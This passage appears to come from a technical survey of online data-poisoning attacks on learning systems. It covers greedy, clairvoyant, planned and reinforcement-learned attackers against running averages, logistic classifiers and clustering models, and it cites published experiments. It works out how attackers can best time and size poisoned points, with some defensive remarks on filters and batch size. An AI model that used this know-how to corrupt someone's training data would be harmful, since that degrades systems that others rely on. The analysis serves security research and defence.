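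With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, a greedy attacker that sets w = λ, the weight that its true cost places on each model, moves the learner only 9 per cent of the way. It counts the benefit of a push once, although about ten later models share in it. The effect of a push on the model fades as 1, 1 − η, (1 − η)² and so on. The sum of these terms, 1/η, is a natural measure of the learner's memory and suggests the weight w = λ/η. With this weight, which is 10 here, the greedy attacker moves the learner 50 per cent of the way, exactly where an attacker who did not discount would leave it.

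| Attacker | First push | Final share of the gap closed | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0% | 100.0 D² |
| Greedy, w = λ | 0.10 D | 9% | 84.9 D² |
| Greedy, w = λ/η | 0.91 D | 50% | 56.0 D² |
| Best constant push | 0.49 D | 49% | 55.8 D² |
| Optimal | 0.65 D | 48% | 55.7 D² |

The costs in the table are for a learner that starts at the true mean and receives clean points equal to that mean. Choosing the right weight lowers the greedy attacker's cost from 84.9 to within 1 per cent of the optimum.

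The calibrated greedy attacker's first push is still too large, at 0.91D where 0.65D would be best. The exact condition for the best push contains a discounted sum over the gaps between the target and all later models. By using one large weight on the next model, the greedy attacker treats every later gap as equal to the next one. This is correct once the learner has settled, so the resting point comes out right. At the start it overestimates the later gaps, because the attacker's own later pushes will narrow them. Discounting accounts for part of the difference in the table. Using the discounted memory, which makes w = λγ/(1 − γ(1 − η)) = 9.08, brings the resting point to 48 per cent and the cost to 55.8D², but the first push is still 0.83D.

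Completing the square in V shows that the optimal attack can be written as a greedy one that scores the next model with weight γp = 4.28, less than half the calibrated weight, and aims 0.59D beyond the real target. Aiming beyond the target offsets the pull of the clean data, and the lower weight keeps the attack from starting too aggressively. An attacker can calculate the calibrated weight λ/η from η and λ alone, but also needs the true mean to calculate the corrected aim.

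The best constant push does slightly better than the calibrated greedy attack, even though it uses no feedback. This advantage depends on the clean data being steady. Feedback lets the attacker correct for random movements of the model, so it becomes more valuable as σ rises. Variation in the clean data adds 5.0σ² to the cost of a constant push and 4.1σ² to the cost of the optimal policy. The cost of the constant push is 1.7 per cent above the optimum when σ equals D, and almost 9 per cent above it when σ is three times D.

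### Learners with more than one parameter

The same method works for a learner with many parameters as long as its update is linear. Let x be the state, measured from the point where the attacker would like it, and let the next state be Ax + Bu, where A and B are matrices. With a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the coefficient p becomes a matrix M that solves the discounted Riccati equation:

M = Q + γAᵀMA − γ²AᵀMB(R + γBᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

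For the running average, A = 1 − η, B = η, Q = λ and R = 1, and the equation reduces to the one for p. This version has no linear term because it is for systems that would stay at the preferred point once there, whereas clean data would pull a poisoned learner away. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) derives the solution with a linear term included. The term leaves the equation for M unchanged and adds a constant to the action, like the 0.241D in the push on the running average.

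A running average with momentum fits this framework too, since the model and the accumulated gradient both follow linear rules.

When the state has more than one variable, however, it need not settle under an optimal attack. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables that return to zero if nobody acts on them. Under the optimal policy, they still return to zero for most discount factors but grow without limit when γ lies between 0.02 and 0.12. A controller who discounts this heavily takes a small immediate gain and ignores the growth it causes later. The running average can't behave like this, because the best attack multiplies its distance from the resting point by (1 − η)/(1 + γη²p) at each step, and this factor is always between 0 and 1. In general, the problem disappears when γ is close enough to 1, as it is in most work on poisoning.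 It would matter for an attacker who discounts heavily because they expect to lose access within a few updates, since the usual shortcut of studying only the resting point assumes that the state settles.

Most learners are not linear in the data. A linear regression model that trains by gradient descent follows

θ′ = θ − η(θ · x − y)x

where x is now the input and y its label. If the attacker changes the input, the action appears twice and multiplies itself. If the attacker changes only the label, the action enters linearly. The update then has random coefficients, because x differs from one point to the next, but it is close enough to the running average for exact results.

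### Label attacks on a linear learner

Margiotta and colleagues analyse attacks of this kind in a teacher-student model, a standard setup in the statistical physics of learning. A fixed network, the teacher, produces the clean labels, and the learner, the student, is trained to match it. The attack adds a second fixed network that produces the target labels. The attacker chooses the number a that mixes the two labels, as described in the previous section. Because both fixed networks are known, one can measure exactly how far the student has moved from the teacher towards the target network.

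The comparison includes four attackers. The first uses the same value of a at every step, the second is greedy, and the third learns a policy by reinforcement learning. The fourth, called clairvoyant, knows all the future data, so it provides a standard for the other three.

For a linear learner, let d be the share of the distance from the clean weights to the target weights that the learner has covered. With very large batches, each update moves d a small fraction of the way towards a, just as each update moves the running average towards the point it receives. A constant attack therefore ends at d = a. If C is the price of perturbation relative to the goal cost, the long-run cost per step is proportional to

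Ca² + (1 − a)²

This is smallest at a = 1/(C + 1), so the learner ends 1/(C + 1) of the way to the target, which is halfway at C = 1 and a fifth of the way at C = 4. Since C corresponds to 1/λ, this fraction equals λ/(1 + λ), the undiscounted result for the running average.

The greedy attacker reaches the same point with the weight of 50 from the previous section. This is again the weight λ/η, with 0.02 in place of η because each update removes on average 0.02 of this learner's error.

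The published formula minimises the long-run average cost, whereas the attacker's stated objective is a discounted total with γ = 0.995. For this learner, putting η = 0.02, γ = 0.995 and λ = 1 into the formula for κ gives a resting point of 44 per cent instead of 50. An attacker who minimised the discounted total would therefore push less than one who followed the published formula.

### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

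Suppose the learner is a classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of its output, and the attacker wants to reverse every answer. The target weights are then the clean weights multiplied by −1, and a learner that has covered a share d of the distance has weights equal to 1 − 2d times the clean ones. This factor is positive while d is below one half, so it shrinks the outputs without changing their signs, and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Once d exceeds one half, every sign is wrong and accuracy is zero.

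Since d = 1/(C + 1), the change happens at C = 1. Margiotta and colleagues prove that the accuracy jumps there, although the weights change smoothly. At C = 1.1 the classifier still makes no mistakes, even though its weights have shrunk to 5 per cent of their proper size. When C falls just below 1, the attack reverses all its answers.

An operator who monitors only accuracy would get no warning of this jump, but the squared error on clean data rises before it. At C = 3, when d is a quarter and the accuracy is still perfect, the squared error is already a quarter of that of a model that always outputs zero. In practice the jump would be less sharp, because a real learner's weights fluctuate from one update to the next, and near the threshold these fluctuations can be larger than the remaining signal.

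The threshold also depends on the attacker's objective. With the discount factor and learning rate above, an attacker who minimised the discounted total would reverse the classifier only if C were below 0.80.

### Small batches help the attacker

Margiotta and colleagues find that greedy attacks are especially efficient against learners that train on small batches. Small batches vary more than very large ones, which all look alike and give the attacker nothing to react to.

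The reason is that the attacker sees each batch before choosing a. On some inputs the clean and target networks almost agree, so even a full switch to the target labels would teach the learner almost nothing. Where they differ widely, the same a moves the learner a long way for the same effort. The attacker can therefore save effort on the first kind of input and use it on the second.

For normally distributed inputs and small learning rates, one can calculate the size of this advantage. Let q be the average squared difference between clean and target labels in a batch, divided by its long-run mean. The best attacker chooses a = (1 − d)q/C. On average a batch moves the learner in proportion to q(a − d), so the learner comes to rest when d equals the mean of qa, which is (1 − d)/C times the mean of q². For a batch of N inputs, the mean of q² is 1 + 2/N, and solving for d gives

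d = 1/(1 + CN/(N + 2))

For very large N, this is again 1/(C + 1). At C = 1, the learner ends halfway to the target when batches are very large, 55 per cent of the way when they contain ten points, and 75 per cent when it trains on one point at a time. The constant attacker gains nothing from small batches, because its value of a does not vary with q.

The threshold for label flipping also depends on the batch size N. The attacker reverses the classifier whenever C is below 1 + 2/N, which is 3 for single points, 1.2 for batches of ten and close to 1 for very large batches. An attacker can therefore reverse a learner that trains on one point at a time even when the penalty on perturbation is up to three times the limit for very large batches. If a system can wait for ten points before each update, it removes most of this advantage.

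When the steps are small, the greedy attacker with the calibrated weight chooses the same a as the best attacker, so planning further ahead would not improve the attack in the long run. The benefit here comes entirely from reacting to the current batch.

### Poisoning part of each batch

An attacker may be able to alter only some of the labels, and Margiotta and colleagues consider this case as well. Let ε be the share of each large batch that the attacker can alter. The learner then settles at d = εa, because the clean labels hold it back. If the price is still Ca², the best long-run choice leaves it at

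d = ε²/(C + ε²)

With C = 1, an attacker who controls every label in a batch moves the learner 50 per cent of the way to the target. One who controls half of each batch moves it 20 per cent of the way, and can reverse the classifier only if C is below 0.25. If the penalty instead applies to each altered label separately, so that poisoning half the batch incurs half the penalty, the second attacker moves the learner a third of the way and the threshold rises to 0.5.

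In both versions the attacker can in principle compensate for a small share of the data by setting a above 1, which pushes the altered labels beyond their targets. When the attacker's objective barely penalizes perturbation, the best a approaches 1/ε and the learner still ends close to the target. If a limit on the labels keeps a from exceeding 1, then d cannot exceed ε, and an attacker with less than half of the data cannot reverse the classifier. Checking labels for plausibility can therefore help the defender more than modestly reducing the attacker's share.

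For a fixed a, the learner's displacement is proportional to ε, and its extra squared error on clean data is proportional to ε². *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves the same square law for smooth losses when no attacker reacts to the training.

### From linear learners to neural networks

A neural network forgets different errors at different rates. Close to a minimum of the loss, each update of gradient descent multiplies an error by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that error. With η = 0.1, an error in a direction of curvature 1 has a memory of ten updates, and one in a direction of curvature 0.01 has a memory of a thousand, so no single weight in a greedy objective matches both. Further from a minimum, the curvature also changes as the network learns.

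Margiotta and colleagues therefore tested the linear theory on real images, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their learners included LeNet, a small, early convolutional network, and two much larger ones, VGG11 and ResNet18. The experiments confirmed the main conclusions of the linear analysis, and greedy attacks were again very effective, especially with small batches. This is good evidence that the mechanism is not limited to linear models, but weaker evidence for the formulas, since a network can show the same qualitative behaviour with a different threshold and a different dependence on batch size.

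The paper limits its theoretical claims to the learner's long-run behaviour, so they do not cover an attack that must succeed within a few updates. In the running average, the calibrated greedy attack and the optimal attack differ most during this early period.

They also assume that the data are independent, but in many streams they are not. If high values tend to follow high values, the current point helps to predict the next ones, and the attacker should no longer plan as if every future point will equal the mean. In the running average, the attacker would have to replace D with a forecast that changes at every step. This would weaken a constant attack the most, while a greedy attack would at least respond to the model's actual position.

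The learner also has no defense. It accepts all labels and never changes its update rule. If it lowered its learning rate when its error rose, its memory would change, and a greedy weight chosen for the old rate would be wrong.

### When one step of lookahead is enough

The running average also shows that a rough estimate of the learner's memory is enough to choose the weight. With λ = 1, a weight of 1/η minimises the long-run cost per step. Half or double this weight moves the learner 33 or 67 per cent of the way to the target, and either choice raises the cost by 11 per cent. An error by a factor of ten in either direction raises it by 67 per cent, so ignoring the memory raises the cost substantially when the memory is long.

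This helps to explain why the greedy attackers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments achieve so little. Their clustering experiments use a learning rate of 0.01 and give the next model a weight of 10. For a running average with the same learning rate and γ = 0.99, the calibrated weight would be almost 500. With a weight of 10, the greedy attacker would close 9 per cent of the gap, compared with 83 per cent for the optimal attacker. Their clustering learner is not a plain running average, because it divides each update between several centres, but the mismatch in weights is so large that the comparison is probably still fair. The poor results are therefore evidence against a greedy attack with an uncorrected weight, but they don't show how well a calibrated one would have done.

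Calibration cannot help, however, when a single step brings no measurable progress. In the toy attack on a sound, bent or captured model, the short-sighted attacker stayed idle because the next step had zero benefit, however heavily it was weighted. The same happens if the attacker measures success by the accuracy of the classifier above instead of by its squared error. No small push changes any answer until the classifier's weights pass the halfway point, so a greedy attacker who counts only wrong answers would leave the data alone.

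## Attacks planned with the whole data stream known

When progress takes several steps, the attacker has to plan, and planning is simplest when nothing about the future is uncertain. Suppose the attacker is clairvoyant and knows every clean point z₀, …, z_{T−1}, and their order, before the attack begins. With a deterministic update rule, nothing random then remains in the decision process of Zhang and colleagues:

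choose a₀, …, a_{T−1} to minimise Σ γᵗ g(θₜ, zₜ, aₜ), where θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

When the attacker knows the whole data stream in advance, planning the attack is a deterministic control problem of the kind Zhu described. The attacker does not need a policy, because a fixed list of points does as well as any rule that reacts to the learner. For a stream of 400 points with 50 features each, the list contains 20,000 numbers, which is few enough for gradient methods to handle.

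### A budget of K altered points

Wang and Chaudhuri give their attacker a budget instead of a price per change. The attacker may alter at most K of the T points, each as much as it likes. The learner is a logistic classifier with labels y of +1 or −1, and it trains by online gradient descent with a penalty of weight ρ on large parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ [ ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ) + ρθₜ ], with ℓ(θ, x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y θ·x))

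The learner also has a simple defence, which moves every arriving point to the nearest point in a feasible set where each feature lies between −1 and 1. This prevents attacks that rely on a single point with very large feature values. The attacker can choose points inside the set from the start without weakening the attack.

Let F measure the damage to a single model. The attacker maximises either F(θ_T), the damage to the final model, or F(θ₁) + … + F(θ_T), the damage to all of them. Wang and Chaudhuri call these settings semi-online and fully-online. The damage to the final model matters when a company trains on a stream and then deploys the result. The sum suits a system that people use while it learns, such as a predictor of share prices.

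The attacker would like F to be the classification error, but the error is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wang and Chaudhuri use the logistic loss on 200 validation examples instead. Maximising this loss directly can leave the attacker stuck at a poor local optimum, so they flip every validation label and minimise the loss on the flipped set. This helps because the flipped loss is steepest on the examples that the classifier still gets right. When y θ·x = 3, for example, the flipped loss has a slope of 0.95, while the ordinary loss has a slope of only 0.05.

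### Tracing an alteration through later updates

By the chain rule, the effect of an altered input xᵢ on the final damage is

∂F(θ_T)/∂xᵢ = ∇F(θ_T)ᵀ J_{T−1} J_{T−2} ⋯ Jᵢ₊₁ Bᵢ

where Bᵢ is the derivative of θᵢ₊₁ with respect to xᵢ, and Jₜ is the derivative of θₜ₊₁ with respect to θₜ. For the logistic learner,

Jₜ = (1 − ηₜρ) I − ηₜ cₜ xₜxₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and cₜ is a number between 0 and ¼ that is largest when the classifier is least sure of the point. (The published formula has 2ρ in place of ρ, which does not match the stated penalty.) The penalty shrinks an earlier disturbance equally in all directions, and each later data point shrinks it further along its own direction.

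The products for different points share most of their factors, so the attacker can work backwards from the end of the stream. Let ψ_T = ∇F(θ_T), and then calculate

ψₜ = Jₜᵀ ψₜ₊₁

for t = T − 1, T − 2 and so on. The gradient for the input xᵢ is Bᵢᵀψᵢ₊₁. One forward run of the learner and one backward pass therefore give the gradients for all T points, in a time proportional to Td² for a model with d parameters. Multiplying out each product separately would take time proportional to T²d². If the attacker cares about all the models, each step of the recursion also adds that model's own gradient:

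ψₜ = ∇F(θₜ) + Jₜᵀ ψₜ₊₁

Control theorists call this backward recursion the adjoint or co-state equation. Along an optimal attack, ψₜ is the gradient of the value function at θₜ, so it measures how much the remaining damage would change if the model moved slightly. The Bellman equation requires the value at every possible model, whereas the recursion needs only its slope along one path. However, the recursion does not guarantee that the attacker will find the best path, since a zero gradient may indicate only a local optimum.

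For the running average, Jₜ is 1 − η and Bᵢ is η, so the recursion gives η(1 − η)^{T−1−i}, the same fading influence as before. For a deep network, memory is the difficulty, because the backward pass needs every intermediate model. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, store a few of these models and recompute the others by rerunning parts of the training in exactly the same order. They combined this method with a training procedure adjusted to make the gradients useful, and their poisoning attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 78 per cent. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91 per cent.

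### Choosing which points to alter

The gradient shows how to alter a point but not which K points to alter. There are about 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 40 points out of 400, too many to try, so Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts.

The Incremental attack calculates the gradient for every point and moves the point with the largest gradient one small step, returning it to the feasible set if necessary. It repeats this until it has altered K different points. The attack is slow because each step changes only one point, and it can get stuck in local optima.

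The Interval attack alters K consecutive points. It slides a window along the stream, optimises all the points in the window together, and keeps the window that does the most damage. With 400 points and K = 40 there are only 361 windows, and the search can skip some of them. However, a single block mostly harms the models just after it, which is a disadvantage when the attack is judged on every model.

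Teach-and-Reinforce uses part of its budget to alter the first points in the stream and the rest to alter later points at regular intervals. With a budget of K = 40 points and half of it used at the start, it alters the first 20 points and then every 19th point. The attacker tries initial shares of 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent and keeps the best. The early changes give the learner a bad model, and the later ones stop clean data from correcting it.

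### What the attacks achieved

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on four tasks: two overlapping clouds of synthetic points in the plane, the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, sandals and boots from a similar collection of clothing images, and spam emails. Each stream had 400 points, and the learner started from a classifier already trained on separate clean data. Its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent on a clean stream.

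They compared the attacks with two simpler ones. An offline attacker generated poisoned points with Biggio and colleagues' 2012 method and put them at random positions. A label-flipping attacker reversed K labels at the start, at the end or at random, and they used whichever placement did best. The online attacks did more damage than both on every task except the synthetic one. Incremental and Interval were the strongest overall against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the strongest against the sum. Knowing the order of the data therefore helped, and so did optimising the points instead of just flipping labels.

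The best positions depended on the learning rate, which was constant, fell slowly as 1/√t, or fell fast as 1/t.

| Learning rate | Target of the attack | Incremental | Interval | Initial share in Teach-and-Reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Final model | End | End | 0% |
| Constant | All models | Start or spread out | Start | 25% or 75% |
| Slow decay | Final model | End | End | 0% |
| Slow decay | All models | Start or spread out | Start | 0% or 75% |
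| Fast decay | Final model | Start | Start | 75% |
| Fast decay | All models | Start | Start | 75% |

Where the table lists two answers, the altered points were more spread out on the two image tasks and closer to the start of the stream on the other tasks.

The backward recursion explains most of this pattern. Suppose that the learning rate is b/t and that, in some direction, the penalty and the later data together shrink a disturbance at a rate k per unit of learning rate. The influence of point i on the final model is then roughly proportional to i^{bk−1}. If bk = 1, all points count equally, as in the plain average. In three of the four tasks, b was 0.25 and the penalty contributed 0.4 to k, so early points have more influence unless the data add more than 3.6 to k. With the penalty alone, the first point has about 200 times the influence of the last. Under a constant rate, later points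 always have more influence. Under slow decay, the last point has more influence than the first only if k exceeds about 0.8. Since the attacks targeted the end of the stream there, the later data were probably shrinking disturbances strongly.

All three attacks did the most damage when the learning rate decayed fast, and they damaged the final model more than the whole sequence of models. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a learner is most vulnerable when a few points largely determine its model. As a defence, they suggest, but did not test, using the average of the models from the second half of training so far. Averaging should dilute a late attack on a learner with a constant learning rate, but it is less promising under fast decay, because all the later models may still contain the early damage.

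An attack can ruin the final model without doing much harm along the way. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, give two examples with the same learner, the same cap on input length and one poisoned point for every ten clean ones. In the easier task, the input is a single number and the label is its sign. The learner can learn the whole rule from each clean point, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10 per cent of the clean points. In the harder task, there are 10,000 features and each clean point involves only one of them, while a poisoned point can mislead the learner about all of them at once. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean points.

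### The fastest route to a target model

An attacker may want to finish quickly, for example to avoid detection. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) look for the shortest sequence of examples that takes a learner from θ₀ to exactly θ†. The teacher, who may be an attacker, supplies every example, so there is no clean data to predict. The learner is a linear regression model trained by gradient descent. Each input x has length at most 1, and each label y has absolute value at most 1.

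When the learning rate is small, the model moves almost continuously, and one unit of time corresponds to 1/η updates. Pontryagin's principle, a central result of control theory, gives conditions that any fastest path must satisfy. For this learner, there must be a vector ψ that changes along with the model so that

dθ/dt = (y − θ·x) x

dψ/dt = (ψ·x) x

(x, y) minimises (y − θ·x)(ψ·x) over all allowed examples, and the minimum is −1

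The first line is the learner's update. The second line is the backward recursion in continuous time, because J is I − ηxxᵀ for this learner. The vector ψ is the gradient of the remaining time, so the product in the third line is the rate at which the remaining time changes. On a fastest path, each second of teaching must shorten the remaining time by one second, and no allowed example could shorten it by more.

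The product in the third line is linear in y, so the best label is always at its limit. Lessard and colleagues prove that at least one fastest path lies in a plane, however many parameters the model has, which greatly reduces the search. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Between (−2, 1) and (1, 0), Lessard and colleagues found two paths that satisfy all of them but take different amounts of time.

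A greedy teacher instead chooses the example that brings the next model closest to the target. With η = 0.01 and a target of (1, 0), it needs 219 examples when the model starts at (0, 1), compared with 151 in the best sequence found. It needs 241 instead of 153 when the model starts at (0, 2.5), and 310 instead of 259 when it starts at (−1.5, 0.5).

The greedy teacher loses time because this learner is much easier to move in some directions than in others. An example lengthens the vector θ only if its label has the same sign as the model's prediction and is larger in magnitude. The increase depends on both the prediction and the error, and a larger prediction leaves a smaller error, so one example can add only about η/2 to the squared length of θ. At a length of 1, an example can therefore move the model straight outwards by at most 0.0025, but inwards by up to 0.02. The greedy teacher's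 first steps are large and quickly reduce the distance to the target, but they bring the model onto the line between the origin and the target too close to the origin. The model then has to move outwards slowly.

The gap between the greedy teacher and the best sequence can grow without limit. In the paper's most extreme comparison, the greedy teacher needs 10,581 examples and the best sequence needs 346. The published table gives the start as (0, 8) and the target as (16, 0), but this cannot be right under the stated limits, because the squared distance from the origin would need at least about 38,000 examples to grow from 64 to 256. The figures fit the opposite direction, from (16, 0) to (0, 8).

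For the running average, putting more weight on the next model almost fixed the greedy attack. That fix is not available here because the greedy teacher faces no penalty for its choice of examples, so there is nothing to weigh against the next model. Its mistake is the direction in which it moves the model.

### What the clairvoyant attacker is good for

A clairvoyant attacker could choose in advance any list of points that a realistic attacker with the same options would send. Its lowest cost is therefore a lower bound on the cost of any realistic attack on that stream, and the same holds on average over streams. A realistic attacker that comes close to this bound, as the best ones do in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, would gain little from better forecasts. For the running average with η = 0.1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, knowing the future lowers the contribution of random variation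 to the attacker's cost from 4.1σ² to 3.6σ². When σ = D, this reduction is less than 1 per cent of the total cost.

The damage done by a clairvoyant attack is an upper bound only if the attack is optimal. The three attacks of Wang and Chaudhuri follow gradients and may stop at local optima, so they give only a lower bound on the possible damage, and their failure would not prove a learner safe. A proof of safety has to cover every possible sequence of poisoning points. Wang and colleagues give one for a logistic learner without a penalty on large parameters. Each update moves the parameters θ by a positive multiple of yx. If a filter accepts only points for which yx has a negative component in the direction from the starting parameters θ₀ to the target θ†, every update moves θ backwards along that direction. No number of points can then take the learner to θ†, even if the attacker knows the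 whole stream. In their experiments, a filter that limits how far a point may lie from its class centre, measured along the line between the two centres, could meet a condition of this kind while keeping 70 to 80 per cent of the clean data. The result shows only that the attacker cannot reach one particular target model, so other damage may still be possible.

Clairvoyance is a strong assumption to make about real attackers. Wang and Chaudhuri defend it with the usual argument that security should not rely on secrecy. This is a good reason to assume that the attacker knows the learner, but not that the attacker knows what data other people will send later. The assumption is realistic when the learner will read a stored file once in a known order. With live data, even an attacker with a perfect forecast could not safely follow a fixed list of actions. Lessard and colleagues warn that small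 numerical errors accumulate and take the model off the planned path, and they suggest replanning along the way.

Knowing the whole data stream in advance probably helps most when the attacker can alter only a few points. Without that knowledge, an attacker who can alter every point can still correct a bad guess at the next step, but one who can alter only 40 of 400 points must decide whether to use an alteration now or save it for a better opportunity that may not come.

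## Attacks planned without knowing future data

An attacker on a live stream cannot know which clean points will arrive next, but can learn what typical ones look like. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker uses the clean points seen so far as an estimate of the unknown distribution P, plans against that estimate, sends one poisoned point, and repeats these steps when the next clean point arrives. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

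The calculations below for the running average, a simplified clustering learner and the size of the bounds are new and do not come from published work.

### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

Let P̂ be the empirical distribution, which gives equal probability to every clean point on record. The record can include points that the attacker collected before the attack. Replacing P with P̂ gives the attacker a decision process with a known distribution, but its states are still continuous and the Bellman equation is still too hard to solve. Zhang and colleagues therefore simplify it further. Their attacker counts only the next h steps, considers one imagined future instead of the average over all of them, and looks for a list of actions instead of a policy. At step t, the attacker does the following:

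1. Add the new clean point zₜ to the record.
2. Draw h − 1 imagined future points from the record.
3. Find the actions aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁ that minimise the discounted sum of the running costs g over the h steps, using the update rule f to work out each model from the one before.
4. Send aₜ to the learner and discard the other actions.
5. Wait for the learner to update, then return to the first step.

The third step is to solve the clairvoyant attacker's problem using a simulated data stream instead of the real one. Zhang and colleagues do this with IPOPT, a general-purpose nonlinear optimisation solver. It searches locally, so it may miss the best plan.

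The attacker has two reasons to discard the later actions. They respond to points that will probably never arrive, and the last few are too weak because the plan does not count anything that happens after step h. Both problems affect the first action less, since the attacker calculates it from the real model and the real clean point.

Planning against a single imagined future does little harm when the learner is a running average. With η = 0.1, λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and a long horizon, it adds 0.48σ² to the cost of the best policy, where σ² is the variance of the clean points. Knowing the real future would lower that cost by the same amount, which is less than 1 per cent of the total if σ equals the gap D. The attacker could reduce the extra cost to a tenth by planning against ten imagined futures at once, but this would require a larger optimisation.

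A short planning horizon does more harm. The table shows where a running-average learner with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 settles if the attacker replans at every step. The attacker puts a weight of λ = 10 on each model that its actions affect.

| Horizon h | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 9% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 80 | 82% |
| 100 | 83% |
| Unlimited | 83% |

This learner's memory is about 100 updates long, and a plan of that length is practically as effective as one of unlimited length. A ten-step plan achieves more than half of the maximum possible effect.

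### Learning a policy before the attack

Planning requires solving an optimisation problem for every point, which may take too long if the learner updates many times a second. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues learn a policy φ in advance with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for problems with continuous actions.

DDPG trains two neural networks together. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Its training target comes from the Bellman equation:

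Q(s, a) ≈ g(s, a) + γ Q(s′, φ(s′))

The actor is the policy φ, which maps a state s to a poisoned point. Training adjusts its parameters to lower the critic's estimate Q(s, φ(s)). Since the attacker knows the update rule and has a sample of clean data, it can train the policy entirely on a simulated copy of the learner before sending any poisoned points to the real one.

Both the planner and DDPG need the update rule, the current model and a sample of clean data. The planner also needs the update rule in a form its solver can handle, whereas DDPG only needs to run it. DDPG takes a long time to train, but then needs only one pass through the actor network for each poisoned point. The planner needs no training, but for a learner with 30 features and h = 80 it must choose 2,400 numbers before it can send a point. Zhang and colleagues recommend the planner for problems of moderate size where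 the learner updates rarely, for example once a day, and DDPG for large problems with frequent updates.

The planner adds each new clean point to its record, so its estimate of P improves during the attack. Retraining could improve the learned policy in the same way, but in the experiments Zhang and colleagues trained it only once, on data from before the attack.

### The experiment with two clusters

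The first test uses an online version of soft k-means, which divides data into clusters and represents each one by its centre. Every new point pulls all the centres towards it, and the nearest centre moves the most. The clean data are single numbers from two overlapping normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's two centres start at −2 and +2, and the attacker wants them at −3 and +3, so the clean data pull them away from the attacker's targets. The settings are η = 0.01, λ = 10 and γ = 0.99, and the attack lasts 500 steps. The planning horizon is 100 steps in the paper's text but 80 in the plot's legend. The horizon table above suggests that this difference hardly matters.

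Without an attack, the discounted cost over the 500 steps is 3,643. The greedy attack lowers it to 3,372, the learned policy to 1,267, the planned attack to 1,265 and the clairvoyant attack to 1,256. The planned attack therefore achieves 99.6 per cent of the clairvoyant attack's reduction without knowing any future data.

The planned and learned attacks change the data heavily at the beginning. This incurs a high immediate penalty but drives the centres quickly towards their targets, where smaller changes then hold them. The greedy attack makes only slight changes throughout and never brings the centres close to their targets.

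A simplified version of this learner shows where these totals come from. In it, every point belongs entirely to the nearer centre, and each centre receives half of the points. On average, a centre moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards its data at each step, and the formulas for the running average apply with small changes. They give about 3,620 without an attack, 3,370 for the greedy attack and 1,260 for the best possible policy, all within 1 per cent of the published results. The agreement is partly luck, since the published totals come from a single random stream, but it suggests that the solver did not get stuck at a poor local optimum here.

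In the simplified version, the best first push is 3.9, which moves a typical point from 1 to 4.9. The pushes then decline towards 1.7, with half of the decline in the first 35 updates or so. The early points are therefore the easiest to detect. A filter that rejected everything beyond 4 would lose very little clean data but stop many of the early poisoned points. An attacker who knew about such a filter could add it to the planning problem as a limit on actions.

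### Why the greedy attack fails here

The greedy attacker gives the next model a weight of only 10, so for a point that moves a single centre, the best greedy push is about a tenth of that centre's distance from its target. This push is 0.1 at the start and never exceeds 0.2.

Each centre in the simplified learner has a memory of about 200 updates, so matching the weight to this memory, as for the running average, would give a far larger value. The table shows the results for four weights.

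| Attacker | Published cost | Cost in the simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 | 3,620 |
| Greedy, weight 10 | 3,372 | 3,370 |
| Greedy, weight 400 | – | 1,280 |
| Greedy, weight 670 | – | 1,340 |
| Greedy, weight 2,000 | – | 2,350 |
| Planned, or best possible policy | 1,265 | 1,260 |

The weight of 2,000 is λ times the memory of 200 updates, and discounting the later updates reduces it to 670. The weight of 400 comes from trial and error. With a weight of 670 or 400, a greedy attacker would have come within about 6 per cent of the optimum. The greedy attack therefore failed in this experiment because of its weight, and looking one step ahead would have been almost enough with a better one. This also explains why Margiotta and colleagues, who scale the weight to the learner's memory, report very effective greedy attacks.

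However, the choice of weight matters more here than it did for the running average in the earlier example. The weight of 2,000 produces a first push of about 17, and later gains never offset the cost of such large early changes. That weight is nearly right once the learner has settled, but with a memory of 200 updates and γ = 0.99, much of the discounted cost arises before then. A planner computes the right initial effort without tuning.

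### Ten tasks with real data

Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks on ten tasks with real data, five for logistic regression and five for soft k-means. The datasets included banknote authentication, breast cancer diagnosis, sonar signals and the MNIST digits 1 and 7. They reduced datasets with more than 30 features to 30, scaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and created each stream by drawing points at random with replacement. They also chose the initial models and targets at random, so the results don't depend on picking an easy target. The attacker received 1,000 clean points in advance, and each attack lasted 300 steps.

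For a fair comparison, the planner's horizon was set so that planning all 300 steps took no longer than training the DDPG policy. This allowed a horizon of 80 steps on seven tasks but only 20 on the other three, which were logistic regression on fetal heart monitoring data, sonar signals and MNIST.

The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven tasks with the longer horizon, and the learned policy did nearly as well on most of them. On the three tasks with h = 20, the learned policy did better than the planner. Twenty steps is a short plan for a learner with η = 0.01. In the running-average example, a 20-step plan closes 63 per cent of the gap instead of 83. But Zhang and colleagues did not run both horizons on the same task, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the planner's weaker performance. The number of features does not fully explain the short horizons,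 because the clustering task on MNIST also had 30 features and the planner still planned 80 steps ahead.

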